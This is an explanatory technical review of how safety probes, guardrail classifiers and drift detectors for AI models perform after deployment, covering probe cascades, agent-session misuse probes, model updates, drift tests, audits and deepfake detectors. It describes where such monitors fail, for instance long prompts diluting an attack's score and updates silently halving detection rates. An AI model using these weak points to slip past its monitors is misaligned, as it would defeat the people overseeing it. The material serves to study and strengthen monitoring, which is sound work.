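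To find the two thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe take over from both ends, passing the lowest-scoring prompts and flagging the highest-scoring ones. If the probe passes the k lowest-scoring prompts, the total error changes by

Σ_{i=1..k} (error if the probe passes prompt i − error of the language model on prompt i)

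A term in this sum is negative when the language model would raise a false alarm on a prompt that the probe correctly passes. A cascade can therefore be more accurate than the language model alone, and sending the language model more than the optimal number of prompts makes the cascade less accurate.

The language model never receives an attack that the first stage scores below the lower threshold, so a better second stage won't help if a long prompt dilutes the attack's score to almost zero. Kramár and colleagues set the cascade's thresholds on short validation prompts, so an operator with longer traffic would need to check the first stage on long prompts too.

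Anthropic has developed similar systems. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system whose first stage sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier instead of refusing them. Users don't notice a false alarm that the second stage corrects, so the operator can set a lower threshold for the first stage and miss fewer attacks. The system needed 5.4 times less computation than an earlier one with similar robustness, though some of the reduction came from updated models and other optimisations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier paper highlights of January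 2026*.

### From simulated tools to working ones

Language models increasingly work as agents, which run commands and use software tools over long sessions. Developers of monitors need examples of agents doing harmful things, and simulating these takes less work than building a working computer system for each one. In a simulation, a second language model generates fake output for every command.

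In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI tested whether a probe trained on such simulations works when the tools are real. The probe reads the activations of the company's Beam model. A small recurrent network updates a running summary after each token, so the score reflects earlier parts of the session as well as the current token.

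The researchers used automated attackers to produce harmful sessions. A language model then divided each session into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. The results below use a partial AUC that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 10%. Chance performance on this measure is also 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Partial AUC | Partial AUC if training included the test condition |
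|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Working tools | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Working tools | Simulated tools | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Direct requests | Adversarial requests | 0.910 | 0.917 |
| Adversarial requests | Direct requests | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Sessions by DeepSeek V4.1 | Sessions by Beam | 0.897 | 0.926 |
| Sessions by Beam | Sessions by DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Automated attacks only | Real deployment and outside suppliers | 0.698 | 0.836 |

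Training on simulated tools made almost no difference, and chance could explain the drop of about 0.01. A likely reason is that the harm shows in what the user asks for and which commands the agent runs, while the simulation changes only the output those commands return.

The loss is much larger in the last row, where the test sessions came from real deployment and outside suppliers. All the other rows compare sessions from the same collection of automated attacks, with similar scenarios, and even the working tools ran in isolated test environments, not on customers' computers. On the deployment and supplier sessions, a probe trained only on automated attacks did far worse than one trained on a mixture. The two training sets were about the same size, so the mixture helped because of its variety. Training on the mixture lowered the partial AUC on the automated attacks by only 0.007.

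Even with the mixed training data, the probe's false-alarm rate varied with the source of the sessions. The researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new data, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the automated attacks, 6.9% from deployment and about 19% from one supplier, though the supplier sample was small. It flagged 0.6% of 3,217 harmless sessions from a separate collection of coding work.

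The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the main test, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, the best of three language models used as monitors. This comparison favours the probe, because the same labelling procedure produced its training data and the test labels. On an outside benchmark of single requests, all three language models had a slightly higher partial AUC than the probe, and they flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless coding sessions. As with Gemini, the specialised probe had its clearest advantage on data like its training data.

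Long sessions can also bring kinds of harm that no one has collected examples of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before release had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it after adding monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

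### When the monitored model changes

After a model update, the probe receives different activations even if users send the same prompts as before. This is a covariate shift in the probe's inputs.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated such a shift in March 2026. The researchers trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from their embeddings, vectors that a language model computes to represent a whole text. They then added random noise to the embeddings of new comments and left the classifier unchanged. Its AUC started between 0.85 and 0.90, fell only slightly at noise levels (σ) below 0.01, and was close to chance above 0.02. Its confidence stayed high, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 80%.

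The paper describes this as a collapse after a drift of 1% to 2% of the embedding's length, or about one degree. Its formula for random noise implies a much larger change. Each embedding has length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of its d coordinates, so the noise has a typical length of

σ · √d = 0.02 · √896 ≈ 0.60

The noise is therefore about 60% as long as the embedding and turns it by about 31 degrees. Even at σ = 0.01, the noise is 30% as long as the embedding and turns it by 17 degrees.

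Random noise is also a poor stand-in for an update, because it changes each comment's score independently and so scrambles their order. An update applies the same new weights to every text and may move many scores together. The researchers also tried adding one fixed vector to all the embeddings, and report that AUC again fell to about chance. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector changes every score by nearly the same amount and should barely affect their order.

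The paper recommends retraining classifiers after every model update, although it acknowledges that its simulated drift may not resemble real updates and lists the size of real drift as an open question. The simulation is a good reason to test classifiers after every update, since high confidence doesn't show that a classifier still works, but it can't show how often they need retraining.

### What real updates do to probes

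Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied twelve kinds of real update to two open models and tested probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUC by five points or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of tests. Across all the updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of tests of the personal-data probes but only 8% of tests of the refusal probes.

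The updated models usually still contained the information that the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in a sample of cases, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fitted a mapping that converts new activations into approximations of the old ones. Duan could then apply the old probe to the converted activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, under a lenient standard that counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised AUC above 0.70.

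A model update can also make a probe's threshold unreliable while barely changing its AUC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests on 16 publicly released updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed after the update. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. The largest increase was from 1.0% to 15.1%.

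For example, the scores of harmless prompts might follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before an update, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. The update then raises the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The threshold is now only (2.33 − 0.8)/1.2 = 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the monitor flags 10% of harmless prompts. If the update shifts and stretches the scores of harmful prompts in the same way, AUC doesn't change. Shire and Kim found that a shift and a stretch of this kind explained most of the changes they measured.

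The fall in false positives, the more dangerous failure, occurred when Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's false positive rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier value, but its detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC barely changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator might have welcomed the fewer false alarms without noticing that the monitor now missed most harmful prompts.

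It's unclear why Duan found so many large drops in AUC and Shire and Kim found none. Shire and Kim used more training data and reported results for the layer that worked best before the update, while Duan counted results from six layers. Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. The choice of tokens may matter. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models represent the authorship of a text, probes that read the text's own tokens changed little after a model's later training, but those that read the position where the model forms its answer transferred only partly.

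The two failures need different repairs. Shire and Kim tried mapping new activations back to old ones, as Duan had done. This kept AUC high, but with one type of mapping the false positive rate was still far from its target in all 27 tests. They also scored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and used those scores to choose a new threshold. This brought the average false positive rate to within 4% of its target in all nine tests in the first part of the study, without new labels or retraining the probe.

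Duan recommends testing probes after any fine-tuning, trying the label-free repair on those that have become worse, and retraining only if the repair fails. Probes also need a quick check after quantization. The tests should include labelled harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, because a new threshold can restore the false positive rate while the probe still misses more attacks than before.

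Replacing the model with one from another family is harder, because the new activations may not even have the same number of coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each text by its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. If g(x) is the vector of a model's activations for text x, and g(a_i) is the vector for anchor i, the probe receives the angle between them:

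r_i(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) )

With 600 anchors, the probe receives 600 numbers with the same meaning from every model, whatever the model's size. The operator only has to run the anchors through the new model once, without labels. On BeaverTails, a dataset of potentially harmful prompts, an ordinary probe that judged whether a model's answers were unsafe had an AUC of 0.965 on the model it was trained on. An anchored probe had an AUC of 0.949 on its own model and 0.864 on a different one. On a second dataset, the corresponding figures were 0.886, 0.875 and 0.836. Bakker and Louizos found that transfer sometimes failed even on tasks where a probe trained directly on the new model worked.

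## How can an operator tell that deployed data no longer match?

Most checks for a mismatch compare recent unlabelled traffic with a stored reference sample from a period or domain in which the monitor worked well. They use unlabelled traffic because the monitor has to process it anyway, whereas labelling takes reviewers' time. In *SafeML*, an early example from 2020, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues proposed that a system should continue while the two samples are similar and hand over to a person, such as the driver of a self-driving car, when they diverge.

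### Comparing scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs only the monitor's scores. If F_ref(s) is the share of reference scores at or below s, and F_new(s) is the same share for recent scores, the test computes the largest gap between them:

D = max over s of | F_new(s) − F_ref(s) |

When n reference scores and m recent ones come from the same distribution, D exceeds the following limit about 5% of the time:

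1.358 · √( (n + m) / (n·m) )

With 500 reference scores and a window of 100 recent ones, the limit is about 0.149. Suppose 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 75% of the recent ones are, and the gap is no larger at any other score. Then D is 0.15, just over the limit, so the operator gets an alarm. With 10,000 scores in each sample, the limit drops to 0.019, so even a trivial change in traffic can trigger an alarm.

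The test is poor at detecting changes in rare items. If one phone call in 1,000 contains a cloned voice and a new cloning tool changes the score of every clone, D can change by at most 0.001. The operator would need about 3.7 million scores in each sample for a gap that small to reach the limit. The test also misses any change that leaves the overall mix of scores the same, for example when some clones start to score low and an equal number of genuine calls start to score high.

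### Comparing embeddings

A score reduces each input to one number, while an embedding keeps much more of it. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings by measuring how similar their items are:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2σ²) )

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different reference items, and y and y′ are different recent ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, items are as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set a limit, the operator pools the items, splits them at random many times, and finds the value that only 5% of the random splits exceed.

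With enough data, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions. With limited data, its performance depends heavily on σ, which sets how close two items must be to count as similar. The other features can also mask a change in one feature. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, took a table with 14 facts about each person and raised the ages by up to 20 years. MMD with default settings almost never detected this, while KS tests raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days after the change. The study's false alarm counts are less trustworthy. A 5% test repeated on 30 days should raise about 1.5 false alarms, but Singh reports at most 0.4 for KS, and reports the same number when the threshold is stricter.

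### Training a classifier to spot the difference

An operator can also train a classifier to tell reference items from recent ones, then test it on items it hasn't seen. If nothing has changed, its AUC should be about 0.5. With equal numbers of both kinds and an error rate of e, the classifier labels recent items as "recent" more often than reference items by

1 − 2e

An error rate of 30% gives a difference of 0.40. Ben-David and colleagues used this kind of classifier to estimate the distance between domains that appears in their bound. If the classifier is simple enough, the operator can also look at its weights for a clue to what has changed.

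The test on unseen items is essential because a classifier can separate its training items even when the groups don't really differ. Leong randomly split embeddings of harmless prompts into groups of 300 and 200. A classifier sorted its training items with 94% accuracy because each embedding has 768 numbers, which let it memorise 500 items. On unseen items its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

A high AUC shows only that the data have changed. If every customer's email gains a new legal footer, a domain classifier will tell new emails from old ones almost perfectly, but the monitor may work as well as before. In Biswas's tests, the jailbreaks were easy to tell from the home attacks but also easier to catch.

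### Scoring single items

The checks so far need a batch of recent traffic. An out-of-distribution score rates each item by itself, so an operator can send a strange one to a reviewer at once. Three common scores are

maximum softmax probability = max over c of p_c

energy = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Mahalanobis distance = min over c of (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

For each class c, z_c is the classifier's raw output and p_c is the probability it computes from those outputs. The vector v holds the item's internal features, μ_c is the average of v for class c in the training data, and Σ in the last formula describes how the features vary together. An item counts as unfamiliar if its highest probability is low, its energy is high or its Mahalanobis distance is large. With a single feature, this distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between the item and the nearest class average.

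The first score misses confident errors, such as those of a cloned-voice detector that relies on the silence rule. Energy has the same problem, because one large raw output makes the energy low even when that output is wrong. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, but it misses a new kind of harm whose features are close to a class average. It also flags harmless but unusual items.

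### Testing every hour

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each test, so an operator who tests hourly will average 1.2 false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, 71% of days will have at least one. Dividing the 5% among all 8,760 tests in a year keeps the chance of any false alarm that year to at most 5%, but it raises the KS limit in the example from 0.149 to 0.277. The operator would then miss many changes that a test at the original limit would catch.

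Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. One type works like a series of bets that the data have changed. The operator starts with a wealth of W = 1 and updates it after each item:

W_t = W_{t−1} · ( 1 + λ_t · (T_t − μ₀) )

T_t is the new score, μ₀ is the average score in the reference domain, and λ_t is the size of the bet, which the operator must choose before seeing T_t. If nothing has changed, the bet neither gains nor loses on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that W has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α, however long the operator keeps checking. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the alarm goes off when W reaches 20. If μ₀ is 0.10, λ is 1 and every new score is 0.30, W grows by a factor of 1.2 per item and passes 20 after 17 items.

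After months without a change, however, wealth may have shrunk so far that it takes a long time to recover. An e-detector avoids this by starting a new bet of one unit with every item and adding up the wealth of all of them:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · (1 + λ_t · r_t)

where r_t is the new score minus its expected value. If the alarm goes off when M reaches A, the average number of items before a false alarm is at least A. A phone company with 100,000 calls a day that can accept one false alarm a month would set A to 3 million. This sounds slow, but wealth grows exponentially after a change. In the example above, M would reach 3 million within 72 calls.

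The guarantee requires the exact average μ₀, which operators have to estimate. In Leong's simulations of a betting test with a nominal 5% limit, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true average, but between 1.0% and 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores. When both tests had the same reference data, the betting test had a mean delay of 35.7 items, compared with 27.5 for KS.

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the bettor change what it looks for as data arrive. If recent images seem blurry, for instance, it can bet that the next one will be blurrier than the images in a stored calibration set. This is fair as long as the bettor chooses its bet before seeing the next item and without using the calibration set. The false alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration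 set, but 30 items were enough in their experiments. On three real collections of text or images, including one from software that writes up doctors' notes, adaptive tests detected changes faster than fixed tests with the same false alarm level.

### A trial on four safety classifiers

Leong tested a KS monitor on four classifiers of harmful prompts. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful prompts from a different collection. Across the four classifiers, five such collections, 20 random versions of each stream and two window sizes made 800 configurations. To set the alarm threshold for a classifier, Leong ran the monitor on 50 harmless streams, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. This threshold accounts for repeated checking, but only over streams about as long as those 50.

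The monitor passed in 694 configurations, or 86.8%. To pass, it had to raise its first alarm after the change and stay quiet on a separate harmless stream. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 configurations, so the 106 failures were false alarms, not missed changes. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 items, since D can cross the threshold before new prompts fill the window. The delay depended on both the classifier and the type of change:

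| Mean delay in items | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Prompts in Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Prompts inside long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Prompts with optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

These results don't show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. The prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful, so a classifier that works well should give higher scores. A classifier that failed to recognise the new prompts as harmful would give them low scores, and the KS monitor might not raise an alarm. Some of the alarms were also unrelated to harm. The software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifiers scored only the harmless text around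 the harmful request.

False alarm rates on the harmless control streams were between 2.0% and 9.5%. For DeBERTa, Leong also tried a more varied mixture of harmless prompts, including creative writing, code and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% when Leong reset the threshold using the mixture. The reference sample for a drift alarm therefore has to match deployment too.

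### When reweighting fails

After an alarm, Leong tried to adapt the classifiers without new labels, using conformal prediction. This method gives each prompt a set of possible labels and aims for 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, a person can decide. To adapt to new traffic, Leong gave more weight to old labelled examples that resembled it, as Priye and colleagues did, and estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones. But for three of the four safety classifiers, this domain classifier separated the two groups perfectly. It was certain that every old example was old, so all their weights fell to the minimum that Leong allowed, 0.1. Reweighting does nothing when all the weights are equal, and the program gave no error message. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's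 coverage fell by 71.5 percentage points, and reweighting recovered 1.5 of them.

A domain classifier can therefore be excellent at detecting a change but useless for correcting it. Leong avoided this problem by compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions, which made the groups harder to separate. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again with 128 dimensions. The method assumes that only the inputs have changed, but the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so even the successful corrections come with no guarantee.

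### Harmful and harmless shifts

An alarm about changed data is useful only if the change matters. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxicity moderation, points out that a statistically detectable shift doesn't always make moderation less safe. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend two separate tests. The first is for any change in the data, and the second is for a drop in performance larger than a tolerance τ:

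performance before − performance after > τ

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that detecting a change in the data can be very different from detecting a classifier's errors. One image classifier in the paper was right on 93.7% of ordinary test photographs and 80.4% of brightened copies. If a perfect detector of brightened images screened 1,000 photographs of each kind, it would reject all the brightened ones, including 804 that the classifier got right, and pass all the ordinary ones, including 63 that the classifier got wrong.

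The researchers simulated such a perfect detector in 54 tests, pairing each of two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. In some tests, the unfamiliar images showed objects that the classifier had no category for, so all its answers on them were wrong. Even then, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. Six real detection methods also ranked differently depending on whether the researchers scored them on finding unfamiliar images or on finding errors. An operator who wants to catch errors should therefore choose a method by testing how well it finds them.

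Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only the harmful shifts. Their method, D3M, relies on disagreement between classifiers. Many slightly different classifiers can fit the same training data. They mostly agree on familiar inputs, but they can disagree where the training data don't settle the answer, and the main classifier is more likely to be wrong there.

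D3M gives the main classifier a final layer from which it can draw K alternative sets of predictions. For a batch of m unlabelled items, it computes how often each alternative differs from the main prediction, and keeps the largest value:

φ = max over k of (1/m) · Σ_i 1{ alternative k's label for item i ≠ main label for item i }

Before deployment, the developer computes φ for many batches of held-out data from the home domain. In deployment, an alarm goes off when φ for the new data is higher than it was for, say, 90% of those batches. The developer doesn't have to keep the training data but must build the special final layer into the classifier, so an operator can't simply add D3M to a finished product.

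The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each method detected from 10 or 50 items, with the false alarm rate set at 10%. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the training data during deployment.

| Method | Heart disease, new hospitals (10 / 50) | New set of small photographs (10 / 50) | Tissue images, new hospital (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% / 27% | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% |
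| Domain classifier | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11% / 66% | 5% / 4% | 16% / 89% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

With 50 items, the three methods that look for changed data did no better than random alarms on the small photographs, even though the classifiers had become less accurate. The two methods based on disagreement detected most of these shifts. On the heart disease data, D3M's detection rate with 50 items varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

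Nguyen and colleagues also tested a harmless shift, using a model that predicts hospital deaths. They trained it on records from before 2018, and its performance hardly fell on records from later years. D3M raised few alarms on the later records, fewer than the methods it was compared with. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance fell and all the methods raised alarms.

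D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data and the labels change. It could miss a failure if the models it compares share a shortcut. For example, if every alternative version of a cloned-voice detector relies on silence to identify clones, they will all label a clone played over street noise as genuine, and D3M will have no disagreement to detect.

### Predicting a guardrail's errors

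*CorrectGuard* deals with services whose operators are not allowed to read their users' prompts. A second model, trained on public labelled datasets, receives each prompt and the guardrail's decision, and estimates the probability that the decision is correct. The researchers tested it with three guardrails, leaving out one of 13 datasets at a time.

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Best accuracy at predicting whether the guardrail is right |
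|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 58% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 78.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 82.7% |

The best predictor each time was GPT-5.4, a general language model given instructions and ten examples. Since there are only two possible labels, an operator could reverse every decision that GPT-5.4 classifies as wrong and get a guardrail with the accuracy in the last column. GPT-5.4 is thus acting as a second, better safety classifier, and its errors can also change in a new domain. Smaller models trained for the task were less reliable. One based on Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate for two of the three guardrails than assuming that every decision is right.

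The predictions are more useful for deciding which cases need another look. If an operator accepts only the decisions most likely to be correct and tolerates errors in 10% of them, the best predictors with usable probabilities allow it to accept between 24% and 36% of all decisions. The rest could go to a more expensive model. Protecting privacy can sharply reduce this benefit. When the second model received only a scrambled fingerprint of each prompt, the operator could accept 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions at the same error rate, and under 2% of the other two guardrails' decisions.

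### Two worlds with the same messages

The methods so far use no labels from the new domain, so they cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. Suppose people in two worlds send exactly the same messages, and 5% of the messages contain a certain emoji. The emoji is a joke in world A but an offer to sell drugs in world B. A monitor that correctly passes all messages with the emoji in world A would miss every one of these drug offers in world B.

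Any unlabelled test is a rule that turns a set of messages x₁, …, x_n into an alarm or no alarm. The messages have the same distribution in both worlds, so

P_A(alarm) = P_B(alarm)

If the operator sets the test to raise a false alarm in world A at most 5% of the time, it will also raise a correct alarm in world B at most 5% of the time. More messages, better embeddings or a stronger second model won't raise that limit, because the test still relies only on messages, which are the same in both worlds. A method can avoid the limit only by assuming some link between the inputs and the correct labels, as D3M does.

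Real changes of meaning are often easier to detect than this, because people also start using the emoji more, or in different contexts. An operator that changes its own policy already knows about the change, and can give the new text to a model as extra information about the labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) estimates whether a classifier's verdicts are correct under the operator's written policy, and uses the estimate both to correct verdicts and to detect drift. But a written policy helps little if nobody has noticed the emoji's new meaning. To discover it, someone has to read and label a sample of messages.

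### How many labels an audit needs

In a labelled audit, reviewers judge a random sample of recent traffic under the current policy, and the operator compares their labels with the monitor's decisions. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 12.2 percentage points above the measured one with 100 labels, 3.9 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 10,000. These bounds are cautious because they have to hold for any error rate. An operator who knows that the usual rate is about 2% can do better by counting errors directly. Suppose the operator labels 200 items and raises an alarm if the monitor got at least eight wrong. The chance of an alarm is about 5% if the error rate is still 2%, and 79% if it has risen to 5%. To detect a rise to 3% about as reliably, the operator would need around 1,400 labels. The slow detection in *Available Guardrails* is therefore unsurprising,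 since its simulated operator had only about 100 labels to detect a change of 2.5%.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels by letting another model label the rest of the traffic. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = (model's estimate on unlabelled items) + (true rate on labelled items − model's estimate on labelled items)

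If the model estimates an error rate of 4% on 10,000 unlabelled items and 5% on 200 labelled items whose true rate is 6%, the corrected estimate is 4 + (6 − 5) = 5%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, but a better model makes it more precise. The method raises an alarm when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a tolerance, and its limit on false alarms holds however often the operator checks.

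In the experiments, the operator received one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. On images that gradually became noisier, the true error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the same test with labels alone did so at about step 800. A method with no labels never raised an alarm. On questions to a language model, the error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the same two tests raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. The model's labels therefore saved only 30 to 40 human labels, and the experiments allowed a fairly high total false alarm risk of 25%.

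The method also averages the error over the whole period since deployment, which can make it slow to detect a rise. Suppose a monitor has an error rate of 2% for a year, after which the rate jumps to 12%. With a tolerance of two points, the average doesn't pass the limit until three months after the jump. An operator can avoid this delay by restarting the average regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

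Rare harms are much harder to audit. In the invented phone network where one call in 1,000 contains a cloned voice, a random sample of 200 calls will usually contain no clones, so it can reveal a rise in false alarms but not in misses. Reviewers often label the calls that the monitor flags, which gives its precision, but finding misses requires checking unflagged calls. If reviewers check 1,000 of those and find no clones, they can be 95% confident only that clones make up less than about 0.3% of unflagged calls. A 0.3% share would mean about 300 missed clones per 100,000 calls, three times the number that actually occur.

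Operators can make better use of their labels by checking more of the calls with high scores and weighting each checked call by one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers check one in ten of the unflagged calls that scored just below the threshold, each clone they find there counts as ten. But the prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested gave most missed attacks very low scores, so reviewers also have to label some calls that the monitor scores as safe. An operator can also send voices it has cloned itself through the network to measure the miss rate for the cloning tools it has, though not for those that only fraudsters use.

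Some operators can't take a random sample. LG Uplus's phishing monitor keeps the audio on the customer's phone, so the company would have to rely on calls that customers choose to share. Customers are more likely to share a call after losing money to a fraudster or getting a false alarm than after a normal call. The shared calls can reveal new kinds of error, but the company can't calculate an error rate from them unless it knows how likely customers are to share each kind of call.

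## Which training methods repair a mismatch?

The most direct repair is to fine-tune the monitor on labelled examples from deployment. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights w and adjusts them a few examples at a time:

w ← w − η · (gradient of the error on the new examples)

The gradient points in the direction where the error rises fastest, so each step moves the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the step size. If η is too large, the monitor can lose what it learned from the old data, and if it is too small, the monitor hardly changes. Labelling usually costs more than computing, so researchers have also looked for methods that need few or no labels from the new domain.

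### Fakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt et al., 2025) measured how much performance deepfake detectors lose on real-world fakes and how much fine-tuning recovers. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Some items came from posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. Others came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit suspicious media. People tend to submit what they can't judge themselves, so the dataset is probably harder to classify than a random sample of online media.

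Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checkers' reports and looking for signs of AI. A second check of about a tenth of the labels found disagreement on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images, and the researchers conclude that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy. When no source showed whether a recording was real, the team labelled it fake only if it sounded synthetic and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Some audio labels therefore depend on existing detectors, which probably makes audio detectors look better than they are.

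The researchers tested nine released detectors, then fine-tuned each one on 60% of the data for its medium and tested it on the other 40%.

| Detector | Medium | AUC on its original tests | AUC on the 2024 data | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
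| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Average AUC fell by 48% for audio and 45% for images. The paper's headline figure for video is 50%, but its results show a 41% drop, from an average of 0.927 to 0.547. The paper also reports average gains from fine-tuning of 57.6% for video and 4.5% for images, but its table gives about 27% and about 15%. Percentage drops in AUC are a poor measure of the damage because guessing scores 0.5. A 43% drop left FTCN no better than chance.

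Fine-tuning worked best for audio. AASIST's equal error rate fell from 55.2% to 17.0%, though it still missed 24% of fake clips and flagged 12% of genuine ones. For video, fine-tuned GenConViT reached an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the best commercial detector's 0.79 on the whole collection. The companies that make the commercial detectors had not seen the data. Chandra and colleagues suggest that commercial detectors usually perform better mainly because they have better training data, and this result is consistent with that explanation.

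The test items came from the same collection as the training items, so these figures don't measure how long the repair lasts. A detector fine-tuned on fakes from 2024 may need fine-tuning again to detect fakes from 2026.

### Errors that remained

Fine-tuning helped much more with some kinds of fake than with others. Before fine-tuning, GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models such as OpenAI's Sora than on other videos. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 5.4%. Chandra and colleagues attribute most of the original gap to missing training data.

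Detectors were less accurate on partial fakes, even after fine-tuning. When a video contained both real and fake faces, accuracy was 31% lower than on other videos before fine-tuning and 17% lower after it. When the manipulation was outside the face, for example in an object or the location, the gap grew from 17% to 35%. Most video detectors look for faces and treat a fake video as fake throughout, and training on more examples doesn't change that design. The second gap may have grown simply because the detectors improved on altered faces but not on other manipulations.

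The fine-tuned audio detectors also had clear weak spots:

| Feature of the clip | Accuracy compared with other clips |
|---|---|
| Language other than English | 7.2% lower |
| Background noise | 7.7% lower |
| Background music | 17.9% lower |
| Silence | 35.4% lower |

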